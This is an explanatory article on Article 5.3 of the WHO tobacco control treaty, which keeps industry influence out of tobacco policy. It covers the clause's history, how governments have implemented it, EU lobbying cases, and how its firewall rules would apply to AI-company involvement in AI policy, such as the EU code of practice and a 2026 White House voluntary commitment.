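# Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco convention as a model for keeping industry influence out of AI policy

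## What Article 5.3 and its guidelines require

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC, or "the Convention") is a treaty that commits governments to reducing smoking through measures such as taxes, health warnings, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted it on 21 May 2003. It entered into force on 27 February 2005, ninety days after the fortieth state joined. By March 2026 it had 183 parties (the European Union and the states bound by the treaty), according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). The parties cover more than 90% of the world's population, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Parties* page.

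Most of the Convention deals with tobacco products, but Article 5.3, a single sentence, obliges parties to protect their tobacco policy from the industry's interests. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines with 34 recommendations for doing this, such as refusing any draft law that a tobacco company has written. Some critics of AI companies now call for similar limits on the companies' role in making AI policy.

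### The documents behind the clause

Article 5.3 has its origin in American lawsuits against the tobacco companies. These lawsuits, above all one that the state of Minnesota settled in 1998, brought millions of pages of internal memos and plans into public archives. In 1999 an internal WHO report suggested that the companies had tried to block health policy and cut funding for tobacco control within the United Nations. WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed four outside experts to search the archives, led by Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office. Their report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), is based on about 700 documents and about a dozen interviews.

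The committee found that Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988 and drew up a plan that listed 26 threats to the industry worldwide, with WHO's tobacco programme first. Tobacco companies paid consultants who held positions at WHO at the same time. They lobbied developing countries through a growers' association that one company memo called a "front", and they ran a multi-million-dollar campaign to stop or steer a study of passive smoking and lung cancer by WHO's own cancer research agency. The committee concluded that some of these efforts had worked and others had failed, and in some cases it could not tell. It still thought it reasonable to believe that the companies' efforts had done significant harm.

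Much of this depended on nobody knowing who was paying, so the early remedies mostly aimed to reveal it. WHO introduced a form on which prospective experts and advisers had to declare their interests, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001). It still talked to the companies. In October 2000, three months after the inquiry reported, WHO invited several of them to give a new scientific committee their views on modifying cigarettes, and two companies presented to the committee at its next meeting.

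In May 2001 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, took up the inquiry's findings in resolution WHA54.18, *Transparency in tobacco control process* (2001). The resolution noted the committee's finding that the industry had long acted with the "expressed intention of subverting the role of governments and of WHO". It urged member states to be alert to such efforts and to know which of their delegates had ties to tobacco companies, but it did not call for keeping the industry out.

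States negotiated the Convention in six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003. The health ministries gave up a good deal, including a total ban on tobacco advertising, but Article 5.3, the clause on the industry, stayed in the text. In *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the international lawyer Gian Luca Burci (2020) counts it among the treaty's unique features. He describes it as a political statement that delegitimises a whole industry and denies it any direct say in how the Convention is run.

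### The wording of the article

Under Article 5.3 of the convention (WHO, 2003), parties "shall act to protect" their public health policies on tobacco control from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry. This duty applies both when governments set the policies and when they carry them out. The phrase "in accordance with national law" qualifies the duty.

The phrase "shall act to protect" creates a legal duty, and states cannot opt out of it when they join because the Convention allows no reservations. But the article does not list any particular acts. A government that only discloses its meetings with cigarette makers and one that refuses all such meetings could both say they are acting to protect their policies. There is no court to decide between them. The Convention lets parties settle disputes by peaceful means of their own choosing or accept compulsory arbitration,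 and Burci notes that none had accepted arbitration by 2020.

The duty is also limited to tobacco control, which Article 1 of the Convention defines as strategies on supply, demand and harm reduction that aim to improve health by cutting tobacco use and exposure to smoke. This includes tobacco taxes, even though a finance ministry sets them, because the Convention treats price and tax as means of reducing demand. It does not appear to include a cigarette factory's application for a building permit.

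Article 5.3 applies "in accordance with national law", so it does not require a government to act against its country's constitution. For example, if a country's courts protect political donations as speech, the government does not have to defy them. The phrase also leaves each country to write its own rules for carrying out the duty.

The treaty defines the tobacco industry as "tobacco manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers of tobacco products". This excludes growers and shopkeepers, as well as the trade associations, consultants and front groups that appear throughout the inquiry's report. The 2008 guidelines close much of this gap by extending their measures, "as appropriate", to organisations and individuals who work to further the industry's interests. The treaty also requires a tobacco product to contain leaf tobacco, which leaves out many e-cigarettes. The parties have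 since invited one another to consider protecting tobacco control from the commercial interests behind electronic nicotine devices too, as Tobacco in Australia's *WHO FCTC in an Australian context* reports.

### What binds and what does not

The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all parties that governs the Convention, adopted the guidelines unanimously, but they are not law (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022, *Norms, rules and policy tools*, for the vote). WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* use "should" where the article uses "shall", and under their fifth paragraph parties are only "encouraged" to implement them as far as national law permits.

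Burci calls the guidelines non-binding but argues that they may count as a later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means, which the general law of treaties takes into account in interpretation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, takes the stronger position that a party acting in good faith must consider the guidelines when it works out its obligations under the article. Under either view, departing from a single recommendation does not by itself break the treaty. Australia went further in January 2015, when it told the UN Secretary-General, in nearly the guidelines' own words, that it understood itself to be subject to their rule on contact with the industry.

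Writers on public health often conflate Article 5.3 with its guidelines. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, describe Article 5.3 itself as recognising a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, and as a binding requirement to keep the companies out of policymaking. Both the quoted words and the exclusion come from the guidelines. Copying only the binding sentence of Article 5.3 into another field would create a duty to protect policy and very little else. People who cite Article 5.3 usually mean a firewall, a set of rules that keeps an industry out of making policy about it and limits other contact to what regulation needs. That firewall is in the guidelines, which governments have followed unevenly. The guidelines raise the possibility of a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would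 make such rules binding, but the only protocol the parties have adopted deals with smuggling and other illicit trade.

### Principles and recommendations

The guidelines open with four principles. One is the irreconcilable conflict just quoted, which WHO attributes to the product because tobacco is addictive, causes disease and death, and deepens poverty. Another is that the industry should get no incentives to set up or run its business, again because its products are lethal. The other two are that governments should be accountable and transparent when they deal with the industry, and that they should require the same of the industry. A government could adopt these last two for almost any regulated business, whereas the claims about conflict and incentives depend on facts about tobacco. Gilmore and colleagues dispute that the conflict depends on the product. They argue that it lies between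 a company's drive for profit and the public interest, whatever the company sells, and that the product determines only how much harm follows when governments ignore the conflict.

The recommendations come under eight headings, and the one on contact governs the rest. Under recommendation 2.1, parties should deal with the industry "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate it and its products effectively. Under 2.2, any remaining contact should be transparent and, where possible, public, through open hearings, advance notice of meetings or published records. The guidelines do not define "strictly necessary", so in practice the officials concerned decide what qualifies.

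Recommendations 3.1 to 3.4 rule out cooperation with the industry. Governments should enter no partnerships or voluntary arrangements with it (3.1) and support no youth or public-education campaigns that it runs (3.2). They should not accept an industry code of conduct in place of enforceable law (3.3), nor any industry offer to help with legislation or text that the industry has drafted or helped to draft (3.4). These recommendations reflect experience with voluntary agreements. Britain's first, in 1972, put "health hints" on cigarette packs, one of which advised smokers to leave a long stub. An industry planning document from 1989, cited by Gilmore and colleagues, showed that the companies knew such agreements did not work. The companies promoted them because they staved off regulation and provided access to ministers.

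Most of the detail is in the recommendations on people and money:

- Officials who have worked on tobacco policy should tell their institution if they intend to take a job in the industry within a set period after leaving (4.4), and applicants for such posts should declare past or present work for it (4.5).
- Officials should declare and sell any direct interest in the industry (4.6). Public institutions should hold none, apart from those that manage a state-owned tobacco company (4.7).
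- Nobody employed by the industry, or by a body that works to further its interests, should sit on a committee or advisory group that sets or implements tobacco or public health policy (4.8), or join a national delegation to the Conference of the Parties (4.9).
- Officials should accept no payments, gifts or services from the industry (4.10).
- Governments should either prohibit its political donations or require full disclosure of them, as the constitution allows (4.11).

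The rule on jobs is milder than its reputation. It requires notice of a move to the industry and does not forbid one.

Under the guidelines, governments should also require more information from tobacco companies. Under Recommendation 5.2, companies would report periodically on production, market share, marketing spending, revenue, lobbying, philanthropy and political contributions. Recommendation 5.3 adds a register of lobbyists and affiliated organisations, and Recommendation 5.4 adds mandatory penalties for false or misleading information. Trade secrets keep their legal protection. Some of this disclosure is binding under the Convention itself, because Article 10 obliges parties to make manufacturers and importers disclose the contents and emissions of their products to the authorities.

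The sixth and seventh headings deal with the industry's reputation and the favours it receives from government. Governments should not endorse or join the industry's charitable and "socially responsible" projects (6.2), and no public body should accept its contributions, except under a legal settlement or where the law requires the payment (6.4). Governments should also bar companies from publicising such projects, except where the law requires them to report the spending, as in an annual report (6.3). They should give the industry no incentives, privileges or special tax exemptions (7.1 and 7.3). All of this applies equally to state-owned tobacco companies.

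### Exclusion, disclosure and recusal

A conflict of interest here means that a private interest could influence how someone carries out a public duty, whether or not it does. Governments have several ways to deal with one. Disclosure makes the interest known but leaves the person in place. Recusal keeps the person in the job but removes them from the decision involving the interest. Exclusion keeps the interested party out of the process from the start.

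Outside tobacco, governments mostly rely on disclosure and recusal. One week after the Convention's adoption, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, adopted guidelines on conflicts of interest in the public service. The OECD (2003) warned that too strict an approach might prove unworkable or deter people from public office, and it listed support for partnerships with business among its aims. It also said that declaring an interest "does not in itself resolve a conflict" and that a further step is needed, such as recusal, sale of the interest, a transfer to other duties or, in the last resort, resignation.

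The OECD had in mind individual officials with a public duty and a conflicting shareholding. Recusal makes sense for them, but much less for a company's lobbyist, who has no public duty to step back from and has an interest in every decision about the product. Disclosure also has weaknesses in this setting. Gilmore and colleagues, writing about tobacco-funded science, cite evidence that disclosing a conflict does not remove the bias and may make it worse, and that industry-funded authors often fail to disclose at all.

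The tobacco guidelines put exclusion first and use disclosure for what remains. They rule out advisory seats, gifts, partnerships and industry drafts, and call for disclosure of necessary meetings, past employment and lobbying budgets. Governments may either prohibit political donations or require their disclosure. The guidelines do not mention recusal by name, though the general call in 4.1 for a policy on managing conflicts of interest could include it.

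These requirements still allow some contact with the industry. The Australian Department of Health's *Guidance for public officials on interacting with the tobacco industry* (2023) states that it is not meant to prevent "legitimate and necessary engagement" to regulate the industry. The department's *Report on interactions between Health and the tobacco industry* (2026) is a public log of significant dealings since 2016. The log leaves out routine administration, compliance work and replies to letters, which do not count as significant.

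Sources disagree somewhat about when contact with the industry can be necessary. Gilmore and colleagues say governments should develop a policy free of the industry but may need to consult it at certain points, such as implementation. The guidelines are looser, because their paragraph on "any necessary interaction" covers setting policy as well as implementing it. Otherwise, a ministry could not demand data from the industry until its rule was finished, and would have to draft the rule without it.

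### An invented case: the packaging rule

Suppose a health ministry is drafting a rule that all cigarettes must come in plain packs with larger warnings. It has ordered a cigarette maker to supply sales figures by brand and type of pack. The company sends the figures along with three things the ministry did not request: a complete draft of the rule, an offer to place the company's head of regulation on the ministry's packaging advisory group, and a voluntary code under which manufacturers would enlarge the warnings themselves.

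The ministry may take the sales figures. Under Recommendation 5.2, governments should collect this kind of information, and the request meets the test in 2.1 if officials need the figures to design the rule. Under 2.2, the ministry should disclose that the exchange took place, withholding any legally protected trade secrets. Under 5.4, the company should face a penalty if the figures are false.

Recommendation 3.4 rules out the draft text, whatever its quality, because of who wrote it. Recommendation 4.8 rules out the adviser, and would also rule out someone from a trade association that works on the company's behalf. Fully disclosing that person's employer would not make the appointment acceptable, although it might under an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy. Recommendation 3.3 rules out the voluntary code if the company is offering it in place of the rule. If the company says the code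 would be in addition to the rule, 3.1 still applies, because it covers voluntary arrangements of any kind.

A fifth item would be harder if the company wrote that warnings of the planned size cannot be printed on soft packs. That may be true, and the ministry may have no printing expert on its staff. Recommendation 3.4 also covers "any offer for assistance", so officials should not let the company propose a better size. But they can ask the company a precise technical question, publish the question and the answer, and check the answer with a packaging firm that has no stake in tobacco.

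Once the rule is final, the ministry can send the manufacturer its technical specifications. The UK government's *Guidance for government engagement with the tobacco industry* gives this case as an example of necessary contact and advises officials to make every effort to avoid meeting the industry face to face.

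## How far governments have followed the rule

Most governments report protecting tobacco policy from the industry, but few have adopted more than a handful of the recommendations. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the laws, codes and official reports of 155 parties with 24 of the 34 recommendations, as of January 2015. The average party had acted on 16% of the 24, or about four, although 67% of the parties had reported taking action under Article 5.3. Only eight parties had acted on more than half.

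The scoring was lenient, too. A party that carried out only part of a recommendation still earned the full point, so a ban on gifts to officials counted even if it exempted the head of state, as 27 of the 61 bans did. Turkey's limit on gifts was ten times a government minister's salary. Many of the points came from general laws on gifts, political party funding and outside jobs, passed for reasons unrelated to tobacco.

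Governments that had written rules specifically for the tobacco industry usually applied them only to the health ministry. Twelve parties had formal rules for refusing the industry's drafts and offers of help. Only two explicitly extended these rules to other ministries, and only four to third parties acting for the industry. Companies can therefore still try other parts of government. Latvia barred the industry from its state committee on smoking in 2010, while someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked on tax policy in the finance ministry. In Britain in 2000, the industry's access to the Prime Minister's Office appeared to weaken health policy even though other departments had turned the companies away.

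Parties also neglected the recommendations on monitoring, which would make companies report their lobbying and register their affiliates. Without that information, an official who gets a letter from a smokers' rights group cannot easily find out who paid for it. Fooks and colleagues concluded that Article 5.3, as governments then applied it, was "largely an expression of symbolic politics".

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their data. Governments' reports were a poor source, as 28 parties included material that had nothing to do with Article 5.3 and 31 reported no action despite having relevant laws. The researchers emailed the 104 parties that had reported action, using Google Translate to help, and got 15 replies. They could easily have missed unwritten practices, such as a ministry never meeting the companies. The true figure may therefore be higher than 16%, though the lenient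 scoring would have pushed the estimate up.

### The Interference Index

In a more recent measure, the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), campaigners score governments on how they behave as well as what rules they have. A government gets a higher (worse) score if, for example, it lets the industry into policymaking, meets it in secret, takes its donations or gives it tax breaks. Assunta and Dela Rosa explain in *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* that the questionnaire revises one that the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance developed in 2014, and that the latest scores are based on evidence from April 2023 to March 2025.

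Of the 100 countries in the 2025 Index, 46 scored worse than before and 34 scored better. Brunei did best with 14, and the Dominican Republic did worst with 98. The United States scored 94, third from the bottom, although Article 5.3 does not bind it because it has never ratified the Convention. The Council of the EU's *10th Session of the Conference of the Parties (COP10)* lists it among the non-party states that attended the 2024 conference.

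These scores cannot show whether compliance has risen or fallen since Fooks and colleagues made their count, because the two studies measure different things. But some of the same gaps appear in both. Only 14 countries have a register of lobbyists. At least 20 governments worked with the industry through agreements, training sessions or joint action against smuggling. The companies still concentrate on ministries other than health, and sometimes go through foreign embassies. In Cambodia, the Japanese embassy helped Japan Tobacco International reach an agreement with the environment ministry. However, 18 countries adopted new measures or began applying existing ones, and Peru became the ninth country to write Article 5.3 into its tobacco law.

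New Zealand had the steepest fall, from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025. In 2024 its government scrapped laws that would have cut the number of tobacco retailers from 6,000 to 600, taken 95% of the nicotine out of cigarettes and banned sales to anyone born after 2009. It also halved the excise tax on heated tobacco products. According to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025), Treasury officials had told the minister that the tax cut would largely benefit Philip Morris, which had a monopoly on them there. The New Zealand Cancer Society, which wrote the country's section of the report, also objected to staff moving between politics and the industry. Two of Philip Morris's communications staff had held senior roles with NZ First, one of the governing parties.

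The minister, Casey Costello, said the industry had played no part in the government's smokefree policies and that safeguards against its influence had not weakened. She may be right about the written safeguards. New Zealand's score fell partly because a new government wanted different tobacco laws, and rules about meetings cannot stop a government from changing policy. Fooks and colleagues had warned that protections based on habit are easy to lose when the government changes.

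### The European Union

The European Union's record is well documented because its Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has examined the subject repeatedly. In 2016 the Ombudsman found that only the health department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, published all its meetings with the tobacco industry. The tax department began doing so in 2021. Other departments listed only the meetings of their most senior people.

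Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman at the time, then reviewed documents from 2020 and 2021. In her December 2023 *Decision on the European Commission's interactions with interest representatives*, she found maladministration for a second time. Nine more departments, including agriculture, trade and the anti-fraud office, had met tobacco representatives. Some of the officials were too junior for the disclosure rules to apply. O'Reilly listed eleven meetings with missing minutes, including an unscheduled encounter at the World Economic Forum between a former president of the European Research Council and the chief executive of Philip Morris.

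The Commission also had no procedure for deciding whether a meeting was strictly necessary, the test in recommendation 2.1. Officials can apply that test when they choose to. In 2020 the agriculture department cited it when refusing a tobacco company a meeting with the commissioner.

The Commission responded by asking its departments how exposed they were to tobacco lobbying. In its final reply, the European Commission (2025) reported that 40 of 46 had answered. The environment department, which was on O'Reilly's list, was one of the six that had not. Seven departments, including the one for trade (DG TRADE), described their exposure as limited or negligible and considered their existing safeguards sufficient. The Commission promised a "toolbox" of measures for departments to consider. It had also adopted a firmer rule, in force since January 2025, that requires managers, but not staff below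 management level, to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists of every kind within two weeks.

DG TRADE had more contact with the tobacco industry than its answer suggested. In 2025 the French anti-tobacco group Contre-Feu and the industry watchdog STOP obtained some of its correspondence through freedom-of-information requests. Their report, *Behind Closed Doors*, reports that the Commission declared five tobacco meetings between 2023 and 2025 but did not declare several others, particularly in DG TRADE.

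Journalists working from the same documents found that EU staff held at least six undisclosed meetings with Philip Morris International between September 2022 and the end of 2024, according to The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry’s undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026). The company wanted help fighting taxes and bans in ten countries outside the EU, and Commission staff acted on its behalf on three occasions. For example, after Mexico banned vapes and heated tobacco, the company asked for help and the Commission issued a notice treating the ban as a barrier to trade. A spokesperson said the Commission "strictly follows" the treaty and avoids meetings that are not strictly necessary.

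The European Parliament has far more recorded contact with the industry. Its members (MEPs) declared 257 meetings with tobacco lobbyists between 2023 and 2025. In February 2026, 38 MEPs asked the Parliament's president to write Article 5.3 into its rules of procedure. They wrote in their letter, *Tobacco Lobbying and the European Parliament* (Metz, González Casares, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), that Philip Morris International alone had held 121 meetings with MEPs, compared with 12 for the Smoke Free Partnership, an alliance of nearly 60 health groups. They wanted to allow contact only for carrying out or enforcing the law and for collecting technical information that the law requires.

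The Examination's *European Parliament calls for investigation into undisclosed meetings* (2026) reported that the Parliament had not acted on the letter by May 2026. However, the Parliament had urged the Commission to investigate the DG TRADE meetings in *Discharge 2024* (2026), a long resolution on the EU budget that passed by 418 votes to 207. The Commission has to reply to this request but does not have to investigate. In August the current European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her own inquiry. In her letter, *How the European Commission (DG TRADE) handles interactions with the tobacco industry* (2026), she asks for a full list of contacts since 2023 and any assessment of whether each was necessary.

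MEPs' declared meetings with the industry rose from an average of 14.7 a month to 23 by June 2026, according to Batista Cabanas's *Hundreds of meetings, €8 million a year*. The World Vapers' Alliance, a lobby group, reportedly kept meeting MEPs after it was suspended from the EU's lobbying register, according to *Urgent need for strengthened implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025), by Smoke Free Partnership and Corporate Europe Observatory.

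### Putting the rule into law

Ethiopia has gone further than the 38 MEPs are asking. Its Proclamation 1112 of 2019 rejects any collaboration with the tobacco industry in making or carrying out tobacco policy. The country's food and drug agency has held workshops on the law for senior officials and recently used it to close a meeting hall in Hawassa that Japan Tobacco International had sponsored. Ethiopia came sixth in the 2025 Index with a score of 35. Botswana, which bans political donations from the industry, came third with 33.

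The publishers of the Index also gave Ethiopia an award, so its rank and its award are one piece of evidence. A later parliament can repeal such a law, as New Zealand's did with its smoking laws, but that takes a public vote, whereas a ministry can drop an unwritten practice without telling anyone.

### Whether the rule works

It is still unclear whether Article 5.3 leads to stronger tobacco laws or less smoking. Fooks and colleagues called for research on how strong implementation affects the rest of the Convention. The Index does not provide that research, and neither do the EU inquiries, which examined whether officials followed the rule.

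Costello dismissed the Index as "ridiculous", saying that New Zealand's smoking rate was 6.9%, compared with around 17% in Brunei and 23% in France, which had ranked first and third in the previous Index. Her comparison shows that a country can score well and still have a lot of smoking. It is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because smoking rates also depend on many years of taxes, prices and habits. New Zealand's rate had more than halved since 2015, and most of those years came before her government took office.

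Comparing the Index scores with the strength of tobacco laws would not work much better, because the scores partly depend on those laws. New Zealand lost points for repealing its smoking laws, so some correlation between good scores and strong laws is built in. Even with a cleaner measure, it would be hard to tell whether restricting contact with the industry led to stricter laws. A government determined to cut smoking will probably pass strict laws and also refuse to meet cigarette makers, and it might have passed the same laws even if it had met them. A more convincing study would follow countries before and after they restricted contact and compare them with similar countries that did not.

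There is some evidence about the steps in between, mostly from governments' own accounts. Assunta and Dela Rosa note that parties to the Convention named industry interference as their main obstacle in 2025. Brazil reported that a commission drawn from across its government had successfully countered the industry's lobbying of other departments.

A vote in the European Parliament in June 2026 shows how hard it is to trace influence even in a single case. A committee had amended a plan to raise tobacco taxes, slowing the increases, particularly on newer products such as vapes and nicotine pouches. The full Parliament then rejected the amended text by 439 votes to 181. Batista Cabanas says lobbying derailed the law, but the director of the Smoke Free Partnership preferred no text to one that repeated the industry's arguments.

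### The objection about lost knowledge

The industry's main complaint is that contact with governments is necessary "to provide technical information and ensure workable regulations", in the words of EU Reporter (2025). Advocates of harm reduction, who want smokers to switch to vapes and other products they consider safer, also complain of being shut out. In November 2026 one of them, David Zaruk, alleged that the organisers of a European Parliament event on nicotine had cancelled such advocates' registrations, according to Clearing the Air's *Open letter questions access to European Parliament event*.

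Many of these advocates have a stake in the matter. Contre-Feu and STOP found 15 harm-reduction organisations lobbying the EU for the industry's products, eight of them less than three years old. They say tobacco companies fund or belong to most of these groups. Such ties are a reason to check the groups' claims, but they do not make the claims wrong or show who funds any particular critic.

Supporters of the rule reply that it still allows officials to get technical information from the industry. The EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 5.3 does not prohibit every contact with the industry, and the 38 MEPs would still let officials collect the technical facts that the law requires. Supporters also doubt that the information is very useful. Fooks and colleagues describe the industry's submissions to public consultations as weak evidence presented as science, and say officials can show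 that it is weak only by checking it at length.

Officials sometimes use the industry's information even when they distrust it. Norway's finance ministry has relied on tobacco companies for the figures on smuggled tobacco that it uses in setting taxes, despite doubts about their accuracy. Presumably it had no better source. A government that wants to do without such help must pay for its own surveys or legally require the companies to report their figures.

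The reply is weaker when applied to people who use the products. The MEPs' letter would restrict contact with organisations that promote harm-reduction products, whoever funds them. A group of former smokers who switched to vaping and never took money from a tobacco company would face the same limits as Philip Morris. Its members might know things about quitting that neither the health ministry nor the company knows.

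### Alcohol, food and fossil fuels

Campaigners have tried to extend the rule to other industries, without much success so far. Fooks and colleagues reported in 2017 that advocacy groups were asking for similar measures in the UN climate treaty to limit the influence of fossil fuel companies. For its 2023 summit, the UN climate secretariat began asking registrants to state whom they represented, but it did not exclude those companies.

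Alcohol and food had no treaty to which the rule could be added. Fooks and colleagues thought the tobacco guidelines could still serve as a model in these fields, since they turn years of research on corporate lobbying into specific measures. They added that such guidelines achieve little without sustained pressure from campaigners, health professionals and lawyers.

Tobacco campaigners have not always helped the case for applying the rule to other industries. In the 2025 Index, the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control calls the tobacco industry "unique and unlike any other industry", and the 38 MEPs call it "an industry like no other", one whose product prematurely kills half of its consumers. This is a good argument for strict rules on tobacco, but a brewer or an oil company could quote it to argue against similar rules for its own industry.

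## What the rule would forbid in AI policy, and who proposes it

Writers on AI have compared technology companies to cigarette makers for several years, but few cite Article 5.3, and their proposals adopt only parts of it. Most of the proposals concern research funding and disclosure, with much less attention to contact between companies and governments, the main subject of the tobacco guidelines.

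### Who makes the comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a paper about universities, opens with an imaginary conference of 10,000 health policy researchers, largely funded by tobacco companies, where many of the speakers also take tobacco money. Abdalla and Abdalla write that, in line with Article 5.3, policymakers would not turn to those speakers for advice. They argue that machine learning is already in this position, because technology companies sponsor its main conferences and fund many of the people who study its ethics.

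To show how common such funding is, they looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley who had published on the ethics of AI. They could determine how 33 of them were funded. Of these, 19 had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial tie, counting student funding and past jobs. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to be classified.

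Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is too weak a remedy. They prefer "sequestration", which means ending or severely curtailing researchers' relationships with companies, but only for researchers who study the effects of technology on society. They are less concerned about company money for work on technical problems. They propose no rules for ministries or legislatures. They call the analogy with tobacco imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They say they chose it partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" to conflicts of interest. They had no archive of internal company documents like the one on tobacco, and they do not claim that technology companies set out to manipulate academics.

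*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the conference scene and applies the same worry to papers that advise lawmakers. Its example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article whose 17 authors wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments committed to far-reaching rules. Five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

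Casper and colleagues see a resemblance to the 1960s, when opponents of tobacco regulation kept asking for more evidence. They do not show that the five authors' ties affected the article's conclusions, and they describe the people who make this argument as a diverse group. They complain that a policymaker might have read the article differently if the ties had been visible. Recommendation 4.8 of the tobacco guidelines is much stricter. Applied to AI, it would keep the Meta executive off any official advisory group on AI policy, even if the executive fully disclosed the job.

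*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing a firewall. It cites work on tobacco by Lee, who calls for separating public from private interests and for binding rules on contact between government and industry. The paper's own proposals are milder. It asks for more transparency in rule-making and for declarations of conflicts of interest in regulatory processes, at conferences and in scientific publications. It also says democratic regulators should attend to industry's concerns, a recommendation that would be out of place in the tobacco guidelines.

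### Counting the companies' tactics

Birhane and colleagues also tried to document regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. They listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, including lobbying, private meetings, job moves between government and industry, and exaggerated claims about technology. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

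The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had assembled themselves, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The researchers had built their collection from stories about capture, so the Reuters figure is a better guide to ordinary news coverage. It is probably a poor measure of how much lobbying takes place, because most lobbying never makes the news.

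Deciding what counts as a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles independently. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure the extent of capture and cannot show whether these mechanisms changed any regulation. The study also gives only limited support to a firewall. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the mechanisms they found most often involved avoiding the law, for example by disregarding privacy or copyright rules or interpreting them self-servingly, and limits on meetings with officials would not prevent that.

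Such rules would do more to restrict job moves and shareholdings. The researchers found ten prominent cases of people moving between government and the industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in public office. Recommendation 4.6 would have required them to sell it.

### The EU's code of practice

Companies lobby more on the EU's technology laws than on any other EU laws, according to Birhane and colleagues. One of these laws, the AI Act of 2024, places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A code of practice published in July 2025 details how to meet them. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance in another way.

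Model makers took part in the drafting. Birhane and colleagues say the text grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. They mention this in passing and do not trace the changes to particular companies.

Three of the tobacco recommendations bear on the code. Under the clearest, 3.4, governments should refuse any policy drafted "by or in collaboration with" the industry. If the companies' part in the process amounted to collaboration, as it appears to have, the rule would forbid drafting a code this way.

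Recommendation 3.3 fits less well, because it concerns codes that an industry drafts itself and offers in place of enforceable law, while the EU's code explains how to obey an existing law. Recommendation 3.1, which rules out voluntary arrangements of any kind, might apply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind a company whether it signs or not. A strict official would probably reject the code under 3.1, but a more lenient one could treat it as guidance on a statute.

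The European Commission defends the code by saying that independent experts wrote it, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, including companies, academics and civil society groups. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies controlled the process. Meta's refusal to sign supports it a little, since the company complained that the code went further than the Act. But 3.4 applies regardless of who had the most influence. Under the tobacco rule, the experts would have had to write the code without the companies. The experts could still have sent the companies specific technical questions and published the answers, like the health ministry with its cigarette packs.

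### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president; and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to put internal controls on their models, have an outside auditor check the controls, and set up a board committee to review the results.

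Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

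This is the easiest of the three cases, because under Recommendation 3.1 governments should not accept or endorse "non-binding or non-enforceable agreements" with the industry, and the President signed one. The rule applies even if the promises are good. A government following it would have to put the same controls and audits into law, which the text of the commitment says "may make sense" over time. Recommendation 3.3 might also apply if the companies wrote the text and offered it in place of legislation.

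Two smaller parts of the arrangement would also conflict with the guidelines. Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement, a conversation that is hard to defend as strictly necessary for regulation. He also said the executives had agreed to ease local opposition to data centres, for example by giving more money to nearby schools. Under Recommendation 6.4, public bodies should refuse an industry's contributions unless the law or an enforceable agreement requires them. A town could therefore take the money under a binding contract but not as a gift.

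Trump defended the agreement by saying the companies understood they had to police themselves and that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement a start, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

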